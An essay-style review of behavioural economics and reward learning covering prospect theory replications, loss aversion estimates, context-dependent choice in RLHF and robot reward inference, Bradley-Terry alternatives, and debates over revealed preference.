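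The post also describes how confused people can appear to follow prospect theory. A 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, but someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will pick more than that nine times out of ten. A 90 percent chance is worth $22.50 on average, and the same person will pick less than that nine times out of ten. This person seems to overweight small chances and underweight large ones, even though their answers don't depend on the probability.

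Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. Even among people with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors differed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten tasks. About 75 percent of the individual deviations also went that way. Oprea also pointed out that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went through them.

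The reply shows that the effect in mirrors didn't vanish, but it doesn't rule out careless answers. Oprea used chances of 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent. If people answered at random between $0 and $25, more than 80 percent of their errors would go in the direction prospect theory predicts, so a figure of 75 percent is not much evidence of anything more systematic. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries is also hard to interpret, because a person who is careless with one is likely to be careless with the other. Even among the participants without comprehension errors, 12.4 percent gave incoherent answers.

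Oprea's experiment establishes that people can produce the classic pattern when there is no risk, but not that the pattern in earlier studies arose for the same reason. The 19-country replication is hard to explain this way because its participants chose between two options instead of naming a value. Random choices between two options pull the result towards an even split, so they would hide the effect rather than create it. They may be one reason the effects were smaller than in 1979.

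George Wu, one of the four critics, has since compared lotteries and mirrors using choices between two options. People took more risks with lotteries when gains were unlikely than when they were likely, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Only half of them took the lottery with a 10 percent chance, so the results didn't fit prospect theory perfectly.

### How much more a loss counts

Reward learning researchers who want a number for loss aversion often find 2.25, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, traced it to 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who chose between imaginary gambles in three sessions. Tversky and Kahneman reported only the median, but no measure of how much the students differed. Economists were still using the number in stock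 market simulations almost thirty years later.

Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles. In the version published in 2024, the average is 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The old number is therefore somewhat high, but it is fair to say that losses count about twice as much as gains on average.

That narrow range describes the average over many studies, and the studies themselves differ much more. The spread Brown and colleagues estimated in the working paper implies that about two thirds of papers have underlying values between 1.3 and 2.6. All the study features they examined, such as the type of participant or the use of real money, together explained only about 14 percent of the variation.

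Estimates of loss aversion also depend on how researchers summarise their data. A few extremely loss-averse people can pull up a group's average, so studies that reported an average across individuals had a mean estimate of 2.9, while those that reported a median had a mean of 1.8. Unpublished papers gave estimates about 0.27 lower than published ones. This could mean that journals prefer strong results, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

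Two earlier meta-analyses had found less loss aversion. One from 2014 covered shoppers' choices between brands and gave a basic estimate of 1.49. The other, from 2018, refitted one model to the original data from 17 articles on gambles and got 1.31.

The marketing researchers Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. They suggested studying when losses matter more and when gains do, and asked why social scientists had held on to the general principle of loss aversion for so long.

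Critics of the original article accepted part of its argument. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called its conclusion overstated but its overall message worthwhile. Higgins and Liberman (2018) replied that the status quo isn't always a neutral reference point for measuring gains and losses, and that a person may use several reference points at once. A model with a single zero point, such as prospect theory's value function, cannot represent several reference points at once.

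Gal and Rucker disagree with Brown and colleagues less than it seems. Most of the 607 estimates come from choices about money, and more than half of the studies were laboratory experiments. Brown and colleagues also left out most of the research on how much more people demand to give up an object than they would pay for it, because those studies were not designed to estimate loss aversion. An average near 2 is good evidence about gambles for money, but little evidence about how a labeler with nothing to lose compares two chatbot answers.

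People may also turn down a gamble for several reasons. Mrkva and colleagues (2020) mention theories that attribute loss aversion to emotion, feelings of ownership and a bias towards the status quo. If someone refuses an even bet because they prefer to leave things as they are, the refusal does not show how bad losing would feel.

A newer study raises doubts about loss aversion even in gambles for money. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues offered choices with real payoffs to 3,000 people in representative surveys of the US population. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students in laboratories, had found that 70 to 90 percent of participants were loss averse.

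This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which samples from the general population showed more loss aversion than students did. The economist Colin Camerer is an author of both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers. The meta-analysis covers research only up to 2017 and combines many different methods, while Chapman and colleagues used the same approach on samples chosen to represent a whole country. Their result seems the better guide to how many Americans are loss averse, though the meta-analysis seems a better summary of what experimenters have usually found.

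### Where the findings stand

A designer could reasonably use these findings in different ways.

| Finding | Standing | Use in a model of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, framing and small-probability effects | Robust in groups | Predicting what most people will choose |
| Reflection effect | Weaker | Worth testing on the people in question first |
| Losses count about twice as much in gambles for money | Conditional | A first guess, until there is an estimate for the individual |
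| Losses outweigh gains in general | Doubtful | Not a safe assumption about chatbot answers |
| Prospect theory's patterns are mainly mistakes | Disputed | No basis yet for overruling people's choices |

The third row is the most likely to cause trouble because its number is easy to reuse. A system that assumes a weight of 2 for everybody would get both the direction and the strength of the bias wrong for a large share of the people Chapman and colleagues surveyed.

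### What two recent papers cite

Two papers from 2026 draw heavily on behavioural science to criticise RLHF. Their reference lists give some idea of whether this later research has reached reward learning.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that labels often don't reflect real preferences, cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 paper for preference reversals and a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman for framing. Judging by the titles, their list includes no replications or meta-analyses of such effects, though these would mostly have supported their argument. Grether and Plott tried to discredit preference reversals in 1979 but still found them, and Ruggeri and colleagues reproduced a framing effect in every country they tested.

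The other paper, Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), is about choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. Wu's references include no meta-analysis, again judging by their titles, but do include several follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025. One measured people's pupils and suggested that some who don't mention the swap have noticed it at some level. Wu responds that this objection makes no difference to RLHF, because a labeling platform records people's answers but doesn't measure their pupils.

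Wu cites the later research on choice blindness and also models the effect, in the sense used earlier, by running a new experiment on people who compare AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in existing sets of human ratings. These tests are more useful for their purposes than a citation, because an effect's replication in 19 countries, or its failure with gambles, doesn't settle whether it occurs when people rate chatbots.

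The two reference lists show that researchers in 2026 can base an argument on behavioural science without saying how well the classic experiments have replicated. Two lists are too few to show that reward learning as a whole has ignored the replication literature.

### When it matters whether the psychology is right

KTO, the training method named after Kahneman and Tversky, would work just as well if loss aversion turned out not to exist. It weights gains and losses equally by default, and doubling the weight on losses lowered its score on reasoning tasks. A better estimate of human loss aversion would be no reason to change that default. It would matter only for the developers' explanation that such methods work because their formulas reflect human biases.

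The psychology matters somewhat more to a robot that predicts what people will do. But the cup-stacking study fitted prospect theory to its own participants instead of relying on the 1992 estimates, which gave some protection against errors in them. If the fitted formula predicts which cup a person will reach for, the robot can help without an explanation of why the person wants that cup.

A system that infers what someone wants has no such protection. Suppose Anna is only just willing to toss a coin that wins her a guitar on heads and loses her $100 on tails. The system estimates what cash prize would be worth as much to her as the guitar, using the prospect theory formulas with the 1992 values for everything except loss aversion.

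| Source of the estimate | Weight on losses | Inferred value of the guitar |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students | 2.25 | $274 |
| Brown and colleagues' average | 1.955 | $234 |
| The 2014 meta-analysis of brand choices | 1.49 | $172 |
| The 2018 reanalysis of gambles | 1.31 | $148 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | $109 |

Anna's behaviour is the same in every row, but the machine's estimate of what the guitar is worth to her is high if it models her as hating to lose money, and not much more than $100 if it doesn't. The last figure isn't exactly $100 because the formulas also weight the two sides of the coin slightly differently. If Anna is one of the many loss-tolerant Americans, even $109 is too high.

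The gap between the first two rows may be tolerable. In the simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a machine that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did well enough. The bigger risk is to assume a bias that Anna doesn't have. The machine could reduce that risk by first estimating her own attitude to losses from a few gambles with only money at stake.

Even a perfect estimate of Anna's loss aversion would not settle whether it is a preference or a mistake, which is what Oprea and the critics are arguing about. Suppose the machine learns that Anna weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, so she would turn down a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails. If her aversion to losses is part of what she wants, a machine managing her money should turn it down too, but if she is misjudging what the bet is worth, the machine should probably accept, since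 she would gain $25 on average.

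## What became of context-dependent choice in reward learning, 2016 to 2026

In prospect theory, the value of a gamble doesn't depend on which other gambles are on offer. The logit choice rule makes a similar simplification, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It assumes that the odds of choosing one answer over another stay the same when other answers are added or removed. Developers usually train reward models on choices between two answers, and these choices can't violate IIA because labelers never see the same two answers alongside a third. The choices can still conflict with the Bradley-Terry model, for example if labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

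The assumption starts to matter when a developer uses the scores to choose among many answers. The developer might have a chatbot write 100 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or use reinforcement learning to search a much larger set. The scores were fitted to choices between pairs, and no labeler ever chose from so many answers. Roboticists face the problem earlier, when they collect demonstrations, because a person who demonstrates a task implicitly chooses one motion from all the possible ones.

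### Paths that are almost the same

Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right and likes both paths equally. If a robot predicting the person's choice also counts a second path on the right, a few centimetres from the first, the logit rule lowers the predicted chance of going left from 50 to 33 percent. This is the red bus problem, and it is harder to avoid here because a robot's possible motions form a continuum, where every motion has near-copies and some have many more than others.

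Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapted a repair from economics, Faruk Gul and colleagues' "attribute rule", in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. Their version divides each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(path) is proportional to exp(r) / (the sum of the path's similarity to every path, including itself).

Two paths with the same features have a similarity of 1, which falls towards 0 as their features diverge. If the two paths on the right have a similarity of 0.8 and neither resembles the left one, the similarities sum to 1 for the left path and 1.8 for each of the others. The left path then has a 47 percent chance of being chosen, which returns to 50 percent as the other two become identical.

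Bobu and colleagues tested the corrected rule on 77 people online. One group saw a good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 percent of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The logit rule predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, and the corrected rule predicted 47.5 percent. In fact, 41 percent did. This is good evidence against the logit prediction but weaker evidence for the correction, because with only 37 people the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 57 percent.

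The correction also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. Under the logit rule, a motion with many good near-copies looks improbable whatever the reward is, so the robot learns too little from it and too much from a motion with few neighbours. In simulations, each rule recovered the reward better when the simulated people followed that rule. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The researchers didn't know these people's true rewards, so they checked whether the robot reached the same conclusion from different random samples of alternative motions. In the laptop task, the corrected rule gave more consistent results when the robot used a single demonstration and up to 100 sampled alternatives. The plain logit rule gave more consistent results when they pooled all 12 demonstrations.

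The correction handles only one kind of context effect. A new option always takes weight from the options it resembles, so the rule can't produce the decoy effect, in which adding an option makes a similar one more likely to be chosen.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. If the robot assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

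Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing four small maps with patches of lava. Each simulated person picked the best route from one list, and a robot inferred the person's reward as if they had picked from a different list. The table shows how much reward the robot lost, on average, by using the wrong list instead of the right one. A negative number means the error helped.

| Robot's error | Could the person choose the best route? | Average loss |
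|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | -0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | -0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, and the high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes and took the least bad, while every other route on the robot's list was better. The robot therefore concluded that the person wanted long trips through lava, when the person wanted to avoid them. This can't happen if the robot's list includes every route the person considered, because the list then contains a route worse than the chosen one.

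Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list of options that is too long rather than too short. This is sensible, but longer lists tend to contain more near-identical options, which makes a correction like Bobu's more necessary.

### Menus of three or more answers

Developers of language models avoid much of the trouble with context-dependent choice by showing labelers two answers at a time. Xu and colleagues showed that it can arise when labelers see more than two.

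Their experiment used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 a more informative one. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the labelers, telling it to choose a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. As intended, the simulated labelers chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time, regardless of menu size. The researchers trained one reward model on 800 menus with one answer from each chatbot, and it predicted about 70 percent of new choices correctly. They trained another on 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. It did worse than guessing because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

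Labelers who want an informative answer have little preference among the three GPT-4 answers, so they split their votes. Each GPT-4 answer wins about 23 percent of the time and the single GPT-3.5 answer wins 30 percent, even though most labelers prefer the GPT-4 kind of answer. The logit rule can fit these shares only by giving the GPT-3.5 answer a score about 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 answer.

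Xu and colleagues also worked out when the failure occurs if there are two groups of people, each of which likes one kind of answer and picks at random among answers of that kind. For menus of three, their condition reduces to a threshold. If a share z of the chatbot's answers are of the popular kind, that kind gets the higher score only when more than (1 + z) / 3 of the people prefer it. At z = 0.9, the popular kind needs over 63 percent support. The threshold rises with z, so a chatbot that already writes mostly what people like is more exposed to the problem.

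They suggest that breaking each menu choice into pairs might help, though it could have other flaws. It doesn't help in their own example if labelers only pick a favourite. Picking the GPT-3.5 answer counts as three wins over GPT-4, but picking a GPT-4 answer counts as only one win over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then wins 56 percent of the comparisons between the two chatbots. Full rankings solve the problem here, because labelers who want an informative answer rank all three GPT-4 answers above the short GPT-3.5 one. InstructGPT's ranked data was therefore fairly safe from this failure, but Ziegler and colleagues' best-of-four choices were more exposed.

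Some training methods fail even with pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, is meant to make a chatbot reflect the spread of opinion. It scores each answer by the logarithm of the answer's probability. If 60 percent of people prefer one idea to another, training makes each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. With 10 wordings of the popular idea and 100 of the other, the chatbot expresses the popular idea only 13 percent of the time (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one. Ordinary RLHF largely avoids this problem because it trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, and extra wordings of an idea don't raise its score.

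### What the scores average over

Pairs remove the changing menu, but they don't remove the differences between people that made the GPT-3.5 answer win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't see. It could be who the labeler is, what instructions they had or what day it was. They proved that if labelers compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. The argument follows from how training works:

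1. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down.
2. The pushes on an answer balance only when the number of wins the formula predicts for it equals the number it actually had.
3. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more actual wins must end up with a higher score.

Borda count measures how often people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students. If this information has a value of 10 for the 20 percent of users who need it and −1 for everyone else, because it wastes their time, its average value is 1.2. But 80 percent of users would prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking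 by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Under mild conditions, the scores still rank answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others. Careless clicking may roughly fit this description, but income does not, because it affects how people value a Pell Grant much more than how they value a campus map.

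Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The features of the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 77 percent for the harmlessness labels and only 53 percent for the two combined. The low combined figure indicated that something affecting the labels was missing from the data. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into being harmful. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 percent of pairs, compared with 13 percent for a version of their model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range. That version was 66 percent accurate on helpfulness,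 compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

### Adding green

If an answer's score depends on its average wins, it also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show this with five people's rankings of three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to nothing, which raises red's average.

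The last column of the table adds a colour of our own, navy, which everyone finds almost the same as blue but slightly worse.

| | Red and blue only | With green | With green and navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for red | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 15 |
| Votes for blue | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 | 11 of 15 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the first two columns by generating 2,048 comparisons from such a population and training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on them to name a colour. After ordinary RLHF, the model almost always answered blue when the comparisons covered two colours and red when they covered three.

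None of the simulated people changed how they ranked red and blue. The IIA condition that fails here comes from voting theory and requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. Luce's condition instead relates choices from one menu to choices from another. Red is also not clearly the wrong answer, since everyone ranks it first or second and two of the five people rank blue last.

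The navy column is harder to defend, because adding a near-copy of blue gives no new information about what people want. In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang showed that near-duplicate answers can substantially change the rewards that standard RLHF learns, and proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. Bobu's group had applied much the same idea to robot paths five years earlier.

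### Methods without a single score

Some researchers have dropped the Bradley-Terry formula. In 2023, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed training a language model directly on the probability that people prefer its answers to those of a fixed rival, without converting that probability into a Bradley-Terry score. Each answer still gets a single number, its chance of being preferred to the rival's, so the method can't represent a cycle of preferences.

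Rémi Munos and colleagues went further the same year with Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward model with a network that takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer. Training then resembles a game between two chatbots, each trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is an equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time.

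Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is a voting rule from the 1960s called the maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If three answers beat one another in a circle by equal margins, it picks each a third of the time. In their colour experiments, a method of this type answered blue whether or not green was included. When the preferences were circular, it named each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF chose green almost every time, although the preferences gave no reason to favour it.

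These methods solve the problem of cycles but can still ignore minority preferences. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that if 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, both RLHF and the Nash approach will always give that answer when nothing keeps them close to the original model. A chatbot that reflected the population would give the other answer about half the time. Kim and colleagues use the comparisons to estimate the size of each group, but can only narrow it to a range because different populations can produce identical pairwise data.

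### Disagreement or inconsistency

The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether labels conflict because people disagree or because individuals are inconsistent. Here are three sources of data that look the same in pairs:

| Who is choosing | Any two answers | All three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50-50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B | 50-50 | B 50%, C 50% |
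| One person who picks at random | 50-50 | A third each |

A reward model would give all three answers the same score in every row, even though nobody ranks B first in the first row, nobody ranks A first in the second, and the person in the third may not care. A developer could tell the rows apart by showing all three answers at once, or could identify someone who chooses at random by asking them the same question twice.

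Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between labelers and inconsistency within one labeler as mathematically the same, since a labeler's identity and mood are both hidden context. This makes it easier to prove theorems about averages, but it leaves out the decoy effect. In their model, as in those of Xu and Maura-Rivero, each choice comes from some stable ranking, and only the mix of rankings varies. These are all random utility models, which can't produce the effect. Reward learning researchers have thus worked much more on the red bus problem than on the decoy effect. An experimenter could test for the effect by randomly assigning people to see either two answers or the same two plus a third, then checking whether a larger share of people chose either of the original two when the third was present.

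In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on AI judges. They had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one answer and checked whether the models still ranked the other two the same way.

| Judge | Reversals when the swapped answer came last | Reversals when it came first | Cyclical preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
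| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% | 7.6% |

A single judge produced each row, so the reversals can't come from disagreement between people. But the reversals were much more common when the swapped answer came first, so the order of the answers matters as well as which answers are on the menu. Some reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, which the experimenters could have measured by showing the judges the same menu twice.

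Another experiment by the same group suggests that context can affect a judgement even when there are only two answers to compare. The group rewrote answers that AI judges had rejected, making them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The judges changed their verdict about 35 percent of the time when they saw the two answers side by side, but only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately.

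### Models built for changing menus

Outside reward learning, machine learning researchers have developed choice models for exactly this purpose. In 2019, Arjun Seshadri, Alexander Peysakhovich and Johan Ugander published a model in which every other option on the menu adds something to an option's utility or takes something away:

utility of A on this menu = the sum of u(A, k) over every other option k on the menu.

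The logit rule turns these utilities into probabilities. A decoy beer can raise the utility of the beer it resembles without changing the utility of the rival beer, so the model can reproduce the decoy effect. In 2021, Kiran Tomlinson and Austin Benson instead let the importance of each feature depend on the average features of the menu. For example, people might care more about a hotel's price when the other hotels on the page are expensive.

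These models need menus that vary. Given only pairs, the basic version of the 2019 model has a separate free number for each pair, so it can fit any data perfectly, including cycles, but can't predict a comparison that nobody has made. This limitation is probably one reason the models haven't caught on in RLHF. None of the language model methods described above builds on either model. Tripathi and colleagues, who tested menus directly, cite McFadden's 1974 paper for IIA but cite neither model. These are only a handful of papers, so there may be exceptions elsewhere.

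University courses teach the objection. The *Whose Preferences?* slides for Machine Learning from Human Preferences use the example of researchers choosing papers to review, who may lose interest in a paper after reading two similar ones. The slides propose a "contextual Bradley-Terry" model that lowers a paper's score as the reviewer's workload grows. As written, the model lowers every paper's score by the same amount, which cancels out when two papers are compared, so their relative odds still don't depend on which other papers are available. The model could help predict whether a reviewer will take on any paper at all.

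### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

The simplest argument for the formula is that it saves computation. A developer who wants the best of 100 answers needs 100 scores from a reward model, but comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgments. The formula also needs less data. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents IIA as the assumption that makes learning tractable, because it replaces all the possible rankings with one number per option. For ten answers, that means ten numbers instead of more than 3.6 million possible rankings.

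A reward model can also predict the wrong probabilities and still rank the best answer first. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains why RLHF works so well despite breaking many rules of voting theory. Developers usually collect one label per pair, so each answer either beats another or loses to it. If one answer beats all the others in the data, it has the most wins possible, and the reward model gives it the highest score even if there are cycles among the rest.

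However, the colour that wins in the data may not be the majority's choice. Suppose that for each pair of colours in the green example, one of the five people, drawn at random, gives the only label. Blue wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, red wins both of its own 40 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24 percent. Red is still slightly more likely to win than blue, although most people prefer blue.

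A correct ranking is enough for a developer who only keeps the highest-scoring answer. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the developer usually penalises the chatbot for moving away from the original model. If the scores exaggerate a small preference, the chatbot will move further than it should.

Xiao and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the formula. The developer collects several labels for each pair and trains only on the majority's choice. Blue then beats both red and green, and it gets the highest score whether or not green is in the data. This discards the size of each majority, so a 51 percent preference looks the same as a unanimous one. The extra labels also make the data more expensive.

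## Whether choices and labels show what people want, 2008 to 2026

Training on the majority's choice helps only if people's choices reflect what they want. Economists argued over a similar assumption in the 2000s, after psychological experiments and brain scans gave them new reasons to question whether people's choices serve them well.

### Choice as the only evidence

Faruk Gul, whose attribute rule Bobu's group later adapted for robots, and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the strictest position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay that circulated from about 2005 and was published as a book chapter in 2008. Neuroeconomists, who study economic decisions using psychology and brain data, had claimed that such data could count for or against economic models, and that policy should aim at "true utility", meaning what makes people happy, instead of the utility that accounts for their choices.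 Gul and Pesendorfer rejected both claims. Economic models make predictions about choices and none about brains, so in their view only choices can test them. They didn't dismiss psychology altogether, as the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) points out.

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer replied that excluding evidence other than choices is a way of defining economics, and that nobody can argue with a definition. He also described a case in which brain data predicted choices. Some people dislike gambles whose odds they don't know, and one experiment found that the strength of this dislike was correlated with activity in a particular brain region. From that trend, the researchers predicted that people with no activity there would have a value of 0.85 on their measure. Patients with damage to that region later made choices that gave a value of 0.82. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless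 is standard economics really?*, added that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because no general choice procedure can reveal everything in its models.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008) looked for a way to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. They kept choices as the guide to welfare, arguably "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". As Bernheim notes elsewhere, this view goes back to the origins of revealed preference. But they dropped the requirement that choices be consistent. Under their rule, a planner may call x better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

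Suppose a shopper choosing between the $2.60 beer and the $1.80 beer buys the $2.60 one, but buys the $1.80 one when the inferior decoy is also on the shelf. The planner can rule out the decoy, which the shopper never buys, but can't rank the other two. The rule also can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x, because a shopper offered all three could then choose none of them, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something.

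Any rule that ranks more options than this one will sometimes overrule a choice. Discarding suspect choices is an optional further step. An American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus has not shown a wish to be hit, and few people would object to discarding that choice. Choices involving self-control are harder to judge. If someone plans on Monday to skip dessert on Friday and then orders it, some would trust the plan because the person made it away from temptation. Others would trust the order because they think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel thought that choice patterns alone could not settle such disputes. They would keep both choices and accept that a social planner could not say which option was better for the person.

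Reward learning researchers would find the rule hard to use. In the logit model, people choose every option some of the time. With enough comparisons, a labeler would eventually pick each answer in any pair at least once, so the planner couldn't rank any of the pairs. A developer would have to decide how rarely a labeler must pick an answer for it to count as never chosen. A chatbot also has to give some answer, even in cases where a planner could decline to make a recommendation.

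### Whether a preference is more than a pattern

Philosophers meanwhile debated the view that preferences are only patterns in choices. In a 2012 book, Daniel Hausman (not Jerry Hausman, the econometrician) defined a preference as a person's comparative judgment of two options, taking everything relevant into account. Choices depend on beliefs as well as on these judgments. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers from this that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Another objection to this view is that a pattern in choices can't explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many facts under one account, without naming a cause.

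Johanna Thoma defended revealed preference in 2021 with the example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, and tea before important meetings to stay calm. To describe her choices as consistent, an economist has to say that she prefers coffee to tea on days without an important meeting and tea to coffee on days with one, and has to include anything else that could affect her choice in the same way. Thoma doubts that people form such detailed attitudes before they act. If they don't, the preferences economists describe can't be states of mind, and it is simpler to treat them as patterns in behaviour.

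Beck, who disagrees, asks what happens if we see this woman only on days without meetings. "She always prefers coffee" then describes her observed choices perfectly, but it is wrong about whatever in her produces them, which would lead her to choose tea before a meeting. A defender could fairly reply, as a matter of philosophy, that the pattern includes what she would choose on other days, but a machine's data contains only the choices she actually made. To avoid the mistake of the analyst who fitted Harold Zurcher's engine replacements perfectly and then made wrong predictions about less durable engines, the machine needs some information about why she drinks coffee.

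### Machines that start out unsure

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell modelled the problem as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot both act to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one of their examples, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot observes this choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

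Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Acting alone, the person should make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 47. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. So the person does better by making one of each, even though that would be the worse choice without the robot. An observer who took this choice as a plain revealed preference would misread it. The robot interprets it correctly because it assumes the choice was meant to teach it, which works only if the person chooses with the robot's reaction in mind.

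Russell built a general proposal on this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Russell's preferences range over whole futures, so they can include duties and other people's welfare. Behaviour is evidence about these preferences but doesn't define them. The Go champion Lee Sedol's losing move against the program AlphaGo, for example, didn't show that he wanted to lose. Russell's preferences are therefore closer to Hausman's judgments than to Samuelson's purchases, and his proposal avoids much of Sen's criticism. To infer preferences from behaviour, however, the machine also needs information about how people fall short of their goals, which it can't learn from behaviour alone.

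The philosopher Iason Gabriel asked in 2020 whether preferences were the right target. People sometimes prefer things that harm themselves or others, and those who have been deprived may learn to want less. People's behaviour is also a poor guide to what they would want in emergencies that have never happened. Gabriel compared several other targets, including instructions, informed preferences, interests and values. He concluded that, since people disagree about values, designers should look for principles that people with different outlooks could accept as fair.

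### Users who act against their own wishes

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan made a more specific objection in a 2022 paper on online platforms.

1. A platform infers what users want from what they watch or read.
2. People act partly on impulse and partly on reflection, and the two can conflict.
3. An impulse can keep someone watching after the point where, on reflection, they would rather stop.
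4. So time on the platform can rise while users get less out of it, even if the platform's owners sincerely want to please them.

In an example with invented numbers, the first video in a feed is worth 3 to a user on reflection, and each later one is worth -1 because the user would rather be doing something else. After each video, starting with the first, there is some chance that the next one will be too tempting to skip.

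| Feed | Chance of temptation | Average videos per visit | Value of a visit on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| More tempting | 67% | 3 | 1 |
| Second video also worth 3 | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| Much more tempting | 80% | 5 | -1 |

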